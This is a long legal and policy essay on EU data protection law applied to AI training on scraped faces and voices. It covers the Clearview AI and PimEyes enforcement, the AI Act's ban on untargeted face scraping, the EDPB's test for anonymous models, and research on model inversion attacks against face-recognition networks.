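On these facts, the developer in case A should normally lose. Famous people are more likely to expect others to use their photographs, but mainly for news and entertainment. The developer can offer a good opt-out because it has everyone's name, but the opt-out doesn't make the product less intrusive for people who never hear about it.

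A different purpose and a different relationship with the people pictured could reverse the result. A laboratory that uses the photographs only to measure whether existing systems make more errors with some groups, and then deletes them, creates much less risk than a company that sells recognition software. If the laboratory limits itself to 5,000 adult politicians, takes their portraits from official websites, and writes to each of them two months before starting, then their expectations and their right to object both weigh in its favour. Changing only the purpose or only the relationship might not be enough. A commercial developer that writes to everybody is still building a recognition system, and it could have asked for consent in the same letter.

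Case B is much closer, and the developer's choices can decide it. It resembles the EDPB's passing example, but that example covers a text model trained on content that the data subjects had made public themselves, whereas a picture often shows somebody who did not post it. The developer therefore has to compensate with stronger safeguards, such as removing private individuals' names from captions, blurring faces where the model does not need them, removing duplicates, and leaving time for objections. A developer that does all this and avoids sites that block scraping has a good argument that the balance favours it.

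The developer in case B would probably lose if it scraped social networks behind a login or ignored robots.txt, because people could no longer reasonably expect the collection. Its case would also be weaker if it kept names next to faces and let users ask who is in a photograph. The model would then do much of what the software in case A does, and the developer could no longer argue that the faces were incidental. However good its filters are, the developer can also fail if it collects pictures one week and starts training the next, because nobody has a realistic chance to object.

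## The Clearview AI decisions on scraped faces

Clearview AI is an American company that sells police forces and government agencies a search engine for faces, built from photographs on public websites without asking the people in them. Since 2021 seven European authorities have found that it broke data protection law. Their decisions are the closest regulators have come to ruling on case A (the face-recognition model). Clearview goes further than the developer in case A, however, because it keeps the photographs and templates and sells searches of them.

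### From a web page to a match

Clearview's crawlers search public web pages for pictures that contain a face. Software then maps each face, assigns it a set of vectors (an embedding) and stores the face and its vectors in a searchable database, according to the Upper Tribunal's British judgment *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). *Steal Your Face*, a short account of the system, adds that Clearview trained a neural network to compute the vectors. The company also keeps the link to the source page, a description of that page and sometimes a location, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on face search.

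A customer uploads a photograph of an unknown person. The system computes vectors for the photograph, finds the closest ones in the database and returns a report with the similar pictures and their links. Clearview doesn't need to store names, because the linked page, such as a news story or an employer's website, often includes one.

Clearview's database now holds more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*. Clearview claimed just over 3 billion when privacy groups complained to five European authorities in May 2021, so the database has grown more than twentyfold while regulators were ordering the company to stop. One person may appear in hundreds of these images. At that size, a system that wrongly matched one picture in a million would return about 70,000 pictures of the wrong people in each search.

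### Seven decisions

The dates below are those of the decisions, some of which the authorities published months later.

| Authority | Date | Sanction | Legitimate interest | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | No fine; told Clearview to delete one complainant's template | Not decisive, as the case turned on Article 9 | Breached |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million; ban on further processing; erasure of data on people in Italy | Rejected | Breached |
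| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800; order to stop processing UK residents' data and delete them | No lawful basis; under appeal | Breached; under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million; ban and erasure | No lawful basis | Breached |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million; order to stop and erase, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay | Rejected | Not among the breaches |
| Austria | May 2023 | No fine; erasure of one complainant's data; order to appoint an EU representative | Rejected in the alternative | Breached |
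| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million; orders backed by penalties of up to €5.1 million | No lawful basis | Breached |

The authorities reached these results separately because Clearview had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority. Each regulator could act only for the people in its own territory. A company in this position can be fined several times for one database, though this has so far done Clearview little harm.

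### Where the reasoning differs

The Austrian decision is the most useful one for a developer who relies on legitimate interest, because it covers both that legal basis and Article 9. According to the authority's summary in the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), Clearview processed special-category data when it scanned the complainant's face, extracted its unique features and turned them into vectors. This was unlawful because no Article 9 exception applied. For any data that fell outside Article 9, legitimate interest was the only possible legal basis. After weighing the interests at length, the authority found that the complainant's clearly outweighed Clearview's purely commercial ones.

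The CJEU's later ruling in the tennis case does not undermine the Austrian decision, because the ruling concerned the first step of the test and the Austrian authority found against Clearview at the third. The Dutch decision might be easier to challenge, since the Dutch regulator was still arguing at the time that only interests recognised in law can count. But a regulator could drop that argument and still reach the Austrian result.

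France's CNIL, by contrast, did not list Article 9 among the breaches. It found that Clearview had no legal basis under Article 6. In its formal notice of November 2021, CNIL reasoned that people who put photographs on websites or social networks do not reasonably expect a company to build a face-recognition system from them for police use. It also stressed how intrusive the biometric templates were, but treated this as a factor in the balancing test and not as a breach of a separate ban.

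Hamburg's decision was the narrowest. Acting on one man's complaint, the city's regulator told Clearview to delete his biometric template but not his photographs, an omission the privacy group noyb criticised. Austria's order covered both, but again for only one person. IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* quotes noyb lawyer Felix Mikolasch, who complained that the processing seemed to be illegal only for people who objected to it. This describes the order fairly, although its reasoning would apply to almost any face in the database.

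The Austrian authority treated computing vectors as processing under Article 9. In case A, a developer also computes vectors during training, so the decision appears to support the view that training a recognition network needs an Article 9 exception, though only to a limited extent.

Clearview computed its vectors to run a search service, so the Austrian authority had no reason to consider the calculation separately from its purpose. A developer who discards the vectors after each training step could argue that the Austrian case was different. The finding on legitimate interest applies more easily to case A, because the Austrian and French authorities both gave weight to the fact that people had published the pictures for another purpose and did not expect anyone to measure their faces, which is also true in case A.

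### The British appeal

Clearview challenged a decision only in the United Kingdom, where the argument has so far been about jurisdiction. Clearview has no office in Britain and had no British customers by the time of the appeal. UK data protection law still applies to a foreign company if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. But the law excludes some state activities, and Clearview's customers are foreign police forces and security agencies.

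The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled for Clearview on 17 October 2023. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First-tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains that the territorial condition was met because Clearview's processing was related to its customers' monitoring of people's behaviour. However, the activities of foreign governments fall outside the scope of European law, and the tribunal thought Clearview therefore did too.

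The Upper Tribunal overturned that result on 6 October 2025. It made three points about the law:

- The exclusion for activities outside EU law is narrow. It concerns matters that member states have kept for themselves, and a private company does not benefit from it just because its customers are foreign states.
- Monitoring does not require a person to watch anybody. Automated collection, sorting and storage can be enough if the data may later serve to profile individuals, even if another organisation does the profiling.
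- A company's processing can be "related to" monitoring that a different controller carries out.

The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the regulator won on three of its four grounds. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified, and in December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal.

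The Court of Appeal heard that appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Privacy International, a British charity that intervened on the regulator's side, responds that only states can claim the protection given to states. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that the question of monitoring may decide the appeal, because the argument about Clearview's customers would no longer matter if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people.

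No British tribunal has yet ruled on legitimate interest or biometric data in this case. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the 2023 ruling important for how AI companies can use personal data to train models. That seems overstated, since neither tribunal had to consider training. The Upper Tribunal's broad reading of monitoring could matter to developers abroad, and would probably cover a foreign company that collects named faces for others to search. The developer in case B (the image-and-text model) has a better argument that it profiles nobody, but it would need a different argument if it offered its model to people in Britain or the EU.

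### Fines that nobody has collected

The four EU fines add up to €90.5 million. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied, and Dutch penalties could add up to another €5.1 million. The total would be just over €100 million, which matches noyb's rough total.

Clearview has not paid its fines, as far as the authorities and noyb have reported. It did not contest the EU decisions in court, and it called the Dutch one unlawful and unenforceable. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* links the lack of enforcement to the company's absence from the EU. Clearview has no European offices to search or bank accounts to seize, and American courts do not normally enforce another country's penalties. Several authorities ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but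 they cannot easily enforce that order either.

Deletion is difficult in practice even for a company that wants to comply. After the French fine, Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether the person is a French resident. This is true of most pictures, but the web address and language of the page would often give a strong hint. Erasing one complainant's data is easier, since Clearview can search for the face. But its crawlers will collect new pictures of the same person, and the company would have to keep a template for recognising that person in order to exclude them.

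Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In February 2021 Sweden's authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the service without a proper legal basis. The Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations that they can expect heavy fines if they use Clearview. These sanctions work because regulators can collect fines from organisations in their own countries, and they help explain why Clearview says it has no EU customers. They don't stop American agencies from searching Europeans' faces.

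The Dutch authority also said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that the company could not be allowed to go on violating Europeans' rights and "get away with it" (PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*). Despite that headline, prosecutors had not charged anybody. On 28 October 2025, noyb had filed a criminal complaint in Austria asking prosecutors to investigate the company and its executives (Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025)).

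Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime, with up to a year in prison. A criminal case can target individuals, and European states cooperate on arrests in ways they do not on fines, though this might make little difference to an executive who never travels to Europe. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent to profit unlawfully or cause harm, and Clearview would surely argue that it believed European law did not apply to it.

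North American courts have been able to do more, but they have not settled the matter either. In February 2026 an appeal court in British Columbia upheld a ruling that Clearview had broken the province's privacy law. In July the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit threw out a class settlement that would have given the people in the photographs a share in the company's value instead of cash. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges objected to how little the settlement offered the nationwide class, whose representative had not signalled agreement.

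### The orders and the trained network

None of the seven authorities announced an order to delete or retrain Clearview's neural network. Hamburg's order concerned a biometric template, and Austria's covered the complainant's personal data. The Italian, Greek and French orders covered data about people in those countries. The British notice covered Clearview's database and required the company to stop comparing UK residents' faces with it.

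That last part restricts the use of the network but leaves its parameters unchanged. If Clearview obeyed every order, it would delete many photographs and templates but keep the software that made them. It could run its crawlers again and rebuild the database within whatever limits applied.

The omission is understandable, because the complaints came from people who wanted their faces removed from a search engine. The authorities did not need to decide whether model parameters can count as personal data, a question that the EDPB took up only in December 2024. The decisions give strong grounds for ordering the deletion of a scraped dataset and any gallery, but they do not directly support an order against a model trained on that dataset. Regulators would need other arguments for such an order, so the developer in case A still has no answer on the point that matters most to it.

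### PimEyes

PimEyes offers a similar search to the public. Anyone can upload a picture of a face and see other pictures that seem to show the same person, and paying subscribers get links to the pages where those pictures appear. The service began in Poland and later passed to owners outside the EU.

PimEyes has a weaker case against jurisdiction than Clearview. It sells subscriptions to people in Europe, so the GDPR applies because it offers them a service, without any need to show that it monitors them. It also cannot argue that it serves only foreign governments, since many of its customers are private individuals. Some of those individuals might be exempt from the GDPR because they use the service for purely personal activities, but the exemption does not cover the company that supplies the search.

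PimEyes has said that it finds websites and does not identify people. This distinction is thin, because the software must decide which faces belong to the same person to find the right websites, and regulators apply Article 9 to that comparison. The company also presents the service as a way for people to check where their own pictures appear, and it lets people opt out of the results. Both points would help the company if the case reached a balancing test. However, people who want to opt out must first give the company a picture of their face, and a user can upload a stranger's photograph without the stranger's knowledge.

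European regulators have done less about PimEyes than about Clearview. In November 2022, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about PimEyes. A month later, the data protection authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, because it considered the company's answers unsatisfactory. No fine on the scale of Clearview's appears to have followed. PimEyes is arguably the greater danger to most people because strangers and stalkers can use it, so the weaker enforcement probably has more to do with the company's moves abroad than with the merits of the case.

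### The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has targeted this business model by prohibiting AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or CCTV footage. Nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service for that purpose, or use it. The prohibition has no balancing test and no exception for consent. Fines for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

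The European Commission published guidelines on prohibited AI practices in February 2025, which do not bind the courts. The Commission considers scraping untargeted if it collects as many faces as possible without looking for particular people. Collecting pictures of one suspect, or of a group defined in advance, is targeted. A database is covered if it can be used to match faces, even if it has other uses. Posting a selfie does not amount to agreeing to its inclusion in such a database.

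Several things fall outside the ban:

- voice recordings and other biometric data that are not facial images
- scraping that involves no AI system
- databases that existed before the ban and that nobody expands by untargeted scraping, although the GDPR still applies to them
- collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people
- face datasets for training or testing models, if nobody uses them to identify the people shown

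The exclusion for generators helps makers of synthetic face datasets, and the exclusion for voices puts case C (the voice clone) out of scope. Case B is probably out of scope too, because its developer collects pictures of everything and does not organise them by face.

Case A is difficult. The Commission's exclusion for training data suggests that a developer may scrape faces to train a network if it never builds a searchable database. But this developer's photographs are labelled with names and sorted by person, so running the trained network over them once would produce a gallery. The Commission's test covers any database that can be used for recognition. The developer could reply that it intends no such use and will delete the pictures after training. That reply is reasonable unless the developer keeps or publishes the dataset.

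The developer can also argue that its scraping was targeted, because datasets such as WebFace260M began with a list of names, and people on a list are, read literally, a group defined in advance. But that list had 4 million names. If that counts as targeted, a company could avoid the ban by downloading a directory before starting its crawler, which the legislators can hardly have wanted. No court has ruled on the point. A developer with a few hundred politicians on its list is much safer than one with millions of names.

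The ban may largely not apply to Clearview itself. The AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, and foreign systems whose output is used there. If an American police force searches a database in the United States and uses the result at home, none of these conditions seems to be met, even if the face belongs to someone in Lyon. The GDPR's rule on monitoring protects that person wherever the company is, but the authorities that apply it have not been able to collect their fines from Clearview.

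## The legal test for whether a trained model contains personal data

If a trained model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to storing, copying or selling it. The authorities that ruled against Clearview did not have to decide whether its neural network contained any. The Danish and Hamburg regulators both thought that trained models in general do not. The EDPB disagreed in December 2024 and set a test that each model has to pass separately to count as anonymous. The CJEU has since held that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, so the answer also depends on who has the model.

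### The Danish and Hamburg positions

In October 2023 the Danish regulator compared an AI model to a statistical report. Writing the report requires processing personal data, but a report that contains only conclusions and aggregate figures is not itself personal data. The regulator thought the same was true of a model.

The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) makes the fullest argument for this view. It covers only language models, which process text as numbered tokens, usually shorter than a word. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores parameters, not the name as a unit. In some contexts, these parameters make "ller" more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" ("he" would produce *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The authority regards this as a pattern in the language, not as information about a woman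 called Mia Müller.

The CJEU has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argues that each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, whereas a token does not. On this view, the contents of a language model do not "relate" to anybody, so it makes no difference how skilled an attacker is.

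The Hamburg data protection authority acknowledged that researchers had made some models reproduce their training data, but responded with three arguments. First, a model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. Second, an attacker needs the original training data to rule out coincidence, and developers rarely publish it. Third, such attacks take a lot of expertise and may break German law, and the CJEU disregards means of identification that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort.

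By the argument about tokens, text files and digital photographs couldn't contain personal data either, because single letters and bytes carry no information about anybody. Hamburg is also right that no key restores the whole training set, as one would with encrypted text, but if somebody can get one person's address out of a model, the model has kept that address. The argument about effort is better, but the effort varies between models and falls as techniques improve, so it can't support a rule for all language models.

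German regulators did not all take this line. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that in October 2024 the state's data protection authority thought numbers encoding data could be enough to identify a person. The authority wanted providers to check whether other people could obtain personal data from a system's output.

### The EDPB's two-part test

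The Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered no, but it also did not say that such a model always falls within the definition, so authorities have to assess each model. In reply to the token argument, the Board said that information can relate to a person even when its technical form hides the connection, for example when only a machine can read it.

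A model counts as anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely for any person whose data the developer used in training:

- Direct extraction: somebody obtains personal data about that person from the model itself, with little or no use of its normal interface. This includes probabilistic extraction, where the result is a statistical inference.
- Queries: somebody obtains such data from the model's output, whether or not they meant to.

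The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person. Relevant factors include the training data and method, how the developer releases the model, what other information an attacker could get, the cost and time required, and current and future technology.

The words "any data subject" make the test strict, because the test depends on the highest likelihood of obtaining any one person's data, not the average across the training set. If an attacker can recover the data of ten people from a model trained on data from ten million, the average risk is one in a million, but the model still fails the test because of those ten.

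The two parts of the test call for different safeguards. An output filter can reduce the risk that queries reveal personal data, but it does not prevent direct extraction from the model, which authorities should also consider. An authority may still demand less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

### Models that can never be anonymous

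The test is unnecessary if the developer built the model to give out personal data about people in the training set. The Board says that such a model cannot be anonymous. Its examples are a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it (case C) and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training.

The scope of the second example is less clear. It certainly covers a staff directory chatbot if the developer trained the model on the staff records. A general chatbot can also answer questions about politicians, and the Board does not explain whether a developer who expects and welcomes this has "designed" the model to do it. A company that advertises this ability would find it hard to deny that it designed the model for that purpose.

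### The evidence a developer must keep

For every other model, the developer has to prove its claim. The Board expects a thorough evaluation by default. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. The list of relevant evidence is not exhaustive, and no item on it is decisive:

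- Sources: the web addresses the data came from, how the developer chose and filtered them, and why it did not use anonymous or pseudonymised data instead.
- Training method: steps to stop the model from fitting individual examples too closely, and above all privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, explained below.
- Size: the ratio of training data to parameters, since a model with many parameters for each example has more room to memorise.
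- Tests: who attacked the model, when, how and with what results. The attacks should include membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training inputs such as a face.
- Governance: any data protection impact assessment (or the reason for not doing one), the advice of the company's data protection officer, and what the developer told its customers about the remaining risks.

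Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested, so a developer cannot rely indefinitely on a report from the year of release. Erasing the photographs as soon as training ends protects the people in them, but the developer needs to know what was in the training set to run most of these tests properly, so it is sensible to test the model before deleting the photographs.

### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

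The CJEU has not ruled on model parameters. Its most relevant judgment is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, C-413/23 P, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After transferring the Spanish bank Banco Popular to a buyer in 2017, it invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code in place of the author's name. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. Some authors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

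The Court rejected the European Data Protection Supervisor's argument that the comments were personal data for everyone because a key to the codes existed. Replacing names with codes can prevent others from identifying the commenters, and for those others the data may not be personal. For this to apply to Deloitte, the company must be unable to undo the protection while it controls the data, and the protection must actually stop it from identifying the commenters, including by cross-checking with other sources.

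The Court also said that if a holder passes the data on, and it cannot be ruled out that the recipients have reasonable means to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipients do with them. Citing an earlier case about vehicle data, it added that the data then also become personal, indirectly, for the holder who makes them available.

The Court set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. It held that the SRB should have judged its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments, which were plainly personal data at that point. The Court was interpreting the data protection law for EU institutions, but that law's definition of personal data matches the GDPR's, and the Court reads the two in the same way.

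Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach to data protection law. The Swiss law firm VISCHER had already proposed something similar for language models. In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), it argued that whether a model contains personal data depends on the people who write the prompts and can see the output.

A model's developer often still has the training set and can check any suspicious output against it. A customer who runs the model on a closed server usually cannot, so the same model file might be personal data for the developer and anonymous for the customer. If the customer can put the file on a public website, it may no longer be anonymous for them.

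### What the draft anonymisation guidelines add

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the judgment. The Board adopted version 1.0 for consultation on 7 July 2026, and the consultation closed on 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). No final version had appeared by early December.

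Under the draft, a controller first identifies the parties for whom the data are meant to be anonymous, then assesses the data from each party's position. A processor, such as a cloud company that hosts a model for its developer, takes on the developer's position. If the developer publishes the data, the relevant parties can include journalists, unethical companies and criminals.

The controller then applies three criteria:

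- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data with records about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

A model's parameters have no rows to isolate or match, so the third criterion, inference, matters most. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests, and if it comes from the data being tested and not from general knowledge or facts about the population. The Board gives the example that green is a popular colour, so Connor probably likes green, which fails this test. The conclusion is personal data about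 Connor, but that does not make the statement that green is popular personal data.

The best way to tell whether an inference about John Smith depends on his data is to trace how somebody reached it. With a neural network that is often impossible, so the Board suggests comparing the model with one trained the same way on the same dataset without his data. If the inference works equally well on both models, it does not depend on his data. If it works only on the original, that model contains information about him. A developer that has already deleted the training set can try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or population data.

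Nobody will retrain a large foundation model once for each person in it, but differential privacy limits the same difference in advance. The developer adds random noise during training so that, for any set S of possible resulting models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S)

where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1, removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.1 at most. The guarantee has to cover all of a person's data. A developer that applies it to single photographs gives much weaker protection to a celebrity with 200 pictures in the set.

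The draft does not replace the 2024 opinion, but it changes how authorities would apply it. It updates the 2014 criteria that the opinion told them to use. Following the Court's ruling, the opinion's reference to "another person" covers only people who have, or may have, access to the means of identification. The draft keeps the opinion's strict approach to "any data subject". One identifiable person is enough to bring a whole dataset under the GDPR unless the holder handles the parts separately, which is impossible with parameters.

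The draft is more favourable to developers than the opinion on one point. In the opinion, the Board counted extracted data as personal even when they were inaccurate. Under the draft, an attack counts only if its results are close enough to the truth, and the attacker can trust them enough, to treat somebody differently. For example, someone who infers the salaries of a whole workforce and gets one right, but cannot tell which, has not identified anybody. This revives part of Hamburg's point about verification, although an attacker can often check a telephone number by calling it.

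The draft gives less support to Hamburg's other arguments. The Board generally assumes that people obey the law, but an authority can reject that assumption if there is evidence that a prohibition is poorly enforced or that people have ignored it before. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition, so a licence that forbids users to extract training data does not make a published model anonymous. The Board also warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motive, and it expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper.

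### Two copyright rulings on what a model contains

In November 2025, a German and an English court reached opposite results on a similar question in copyright law, within about a week of each other.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court treated memorisation in the models as an act of reproduction, separate from the copying when a model outputs the lyrics. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still produce them in recognisable form. OpenAI has appealed. In July 2026 the same court largely sided with GEMA against the music generator Suno, but that ruling is not final either (*KI-Urteil* (2026)).

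The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that this took place in the UK. The High Court therefore had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the judge's finding that the weights, which were the product of patterns learned in training, "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025), and the case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

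The Munich ruling weakens Hamburg's claim that a model made of probabilities cannot store a text, and the English ruling supports it. Neither decides the data protection question, because copyright protects an author's expression, while the GDPR covers information about people. A model can reveal a woman's home address without copying anyone's work, or recite a nursery rhyme without containing anything about a living person. GEMA also had to show only that the models could reproduce particular lyrics it had chosen, whereas the EDPB puts the burden on the developer, for everyone in the training set. The English judge was also interpreting a phrase in a British statute.

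The CJEU may not settle the point through copyright either. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court thinks Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini models. That opinion concerns the models' output, so the Court could decide the case without addressing their parameters.

### Case A: the gallery and the network

The gallery in case A (the face-recognition model) is personal data because its templates exist to pick people out. Removing the names does little to change this, since under the draft guidelines, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. *EDPS v SRB* does little to change it either, because a company that receives templates with codes instead of names can compare them with labelled photographs from the web if it has a compatible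 network.

Whether the network contains personal data is harder to decide. Its developer did not build it to reveal anything about the people in the training set, so the two-part test applies. Its ability to recognise a film star from the training data is weak evidence that it contains the star's data, because such networks also recognise people they were not trained on. In the Board's comparison, the match would probably succeed on A(D′) as well, and the star's name would come from the gallery.

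The network is more likely to contain personal data if someone could reconstruct a particular person's face from its parameters or find out that the person was in the training set. Membership in the training set matters only if revealing it could affect the person. It would hardly hurt an actor to be found in a collection of film stars, but it could hurt someone whose picture came from a prison or a clinic. Researchers have attempted both kinds of attack on face models, with mixed success.

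The developer also has to check whether the model file still contains the reference lists that ArcFace keeps for each named person during training. If a published file contains them, the developer has in effect published a gallery, and the model is not anonymous. Without them, a network that stays inside one company has a fair chance of passing the test. A published network needs much stronger evidence of anonymity because its developer has to consider everyone who might download it.

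### Cases B and C: famous faces and a known voice

The image-and-text model in case B will probably count as containing personal data, mainly because of famous people. If a user types a politician's name and gets a recognisable likeness, the model has linked a name to a face. A version trained without pictures of that politician could not do this, so the inference depends on their data. It could also affect them, for example through deepfakes, and one such person is enough for this result.

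The developer could argue that a politician's appearance is general knowledge, which the draft guidelines exclude. The draft is unclear on this point, and the final version should clarify it. But the better reading is that "general knowledge" means facts that do not come from data about the individual. Otherwise information about people would stop being personal data once enough others knew it, which is not the law. The developer's best way to make the model anonymous is to remove names and blur faces before training, which would also help the developer at the earlier steps of the legitimate interest test.

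How the developer supplies the model matters. Customers who use it over the internet never hold the parameters, and a filter may stop them from getting anyone's data. For them, the GDPR matters mainly when a prompt or an answer contains personal data. The developer still holds the parameters, so the model remains personal data for the developer.

The voice clone in Case C cannot count as anonymous under the 2024 opinion, because it exists to reproduce one person's voice. After *EDPS v SRB*, an audiobook publisher that knows the clone only as "Voice 17" might argue that it cannot identify the speaker. The argument is weak if recordings of the speaker are online, because software can match the voice to them. It is stronger if the speaker has never published anything, but weakens again once the publisher releases the audiobook and the speaker's friends and colleagues can hear it. The base model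 learned from many speakers before the fine-tuning, and its developer can still try to show that it is anonymous.

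## What researchers have recovered from trained models

The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous depends on what someone could realistically obtain from it, which researchers have studied for more than a decade. In model inversion attacks, they try to reconstruct what a person in the training data looks like. In extraction attacks, they try to recover a specific training example, such as one photograph. In membership inference attacks, they test only whether a given record was in the training set.

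The results also depend on the attacker's access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, like an ordinary customer. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, which anyone can download once a developer publishes them. Both kinds of attack matter legally because the Board's test covers data obtained through queries as well as data extracted directly from the model.

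### Rebuilding faces from a recognition model

The first model inversion attack, in 2014, targeted a model for personalised medicine and inferred patients' genetic markers. A year later, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart applied model inversion to face recognition. Starting with only a name, they searched for the picture that the model most confidently assigned to that person. According to *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019), the results identified people far more often than guessing would, but the faces were blurry and the method did worse on more complex networks.

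Deep networks resist this kind of search because a huge number of pixel patterns score highly and most of them look like noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the search to realistic faces. Their attack is white-box and has two steps:

1. Train a generator on public photographs of other people. It turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic face G(z).
2. Search for the z that minimises L_prior(z) − λ · log C(G(z)). Here C is the probability that the target network gives to the chosen person's label, L_prior is a penalty for unrealistic faces, and λ sets the balance between the two.

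Zhang and colleagues reconstructed faces from networks that had learned to recognise 1,000 celebrities from 30,000 photographs, then had a separate recognition network identify them. For the strongest network they attacked, its first guess was correct 46% of the time, and the right person was among its top five guesses 76% of the time. An earlier method from 2015 scored 0% and 1% on the same network. If the attacker already had a photograph with the middle of the face blocked out, the success rate rose to 82%, compared with 34% for software that filled the gap with a plausible face. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, models that predict better are easier to attack in this way, because a good model has to link faces and labels closely.

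Later attacks had reported success rates above 90%, but Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that many of these successes were false. The network that judged the reconstructions had usually learned the same task from the same photographs as the target, so the two often misidentified the same pictures. Ho and colleagues instead asked Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. The success rate was below 80% in all 27 set-ups they retested. The table gives some of their results, using the attacks' usual abbreviations.

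| Attack | People in the target model | Source of the generator's faces | Success by the old measure | Success by the new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | Flickr portraits | 91% | 28% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | Flickr portraits | 96% | 34% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | Faces in artworks | 73% | 2% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 99% | 74% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Flickr portraits | 89% | 48% |
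| LOMMA | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 90% | 80% |

The new judge also wrongly accepted 4.4% of pairs of real photographs of different people as showing the same person, so a success rate of 2% amounts to failure. The attacks did best when the generator had been trained on the same collection as the target, with success rates between 66% and just under 80%. When it had been trained on Flickr portraits, the rates on faces were between 27% and 55%. The higher range is plausible for case A (the face-recognition model), because anybody can collect more celebrity photographs of the same kind.

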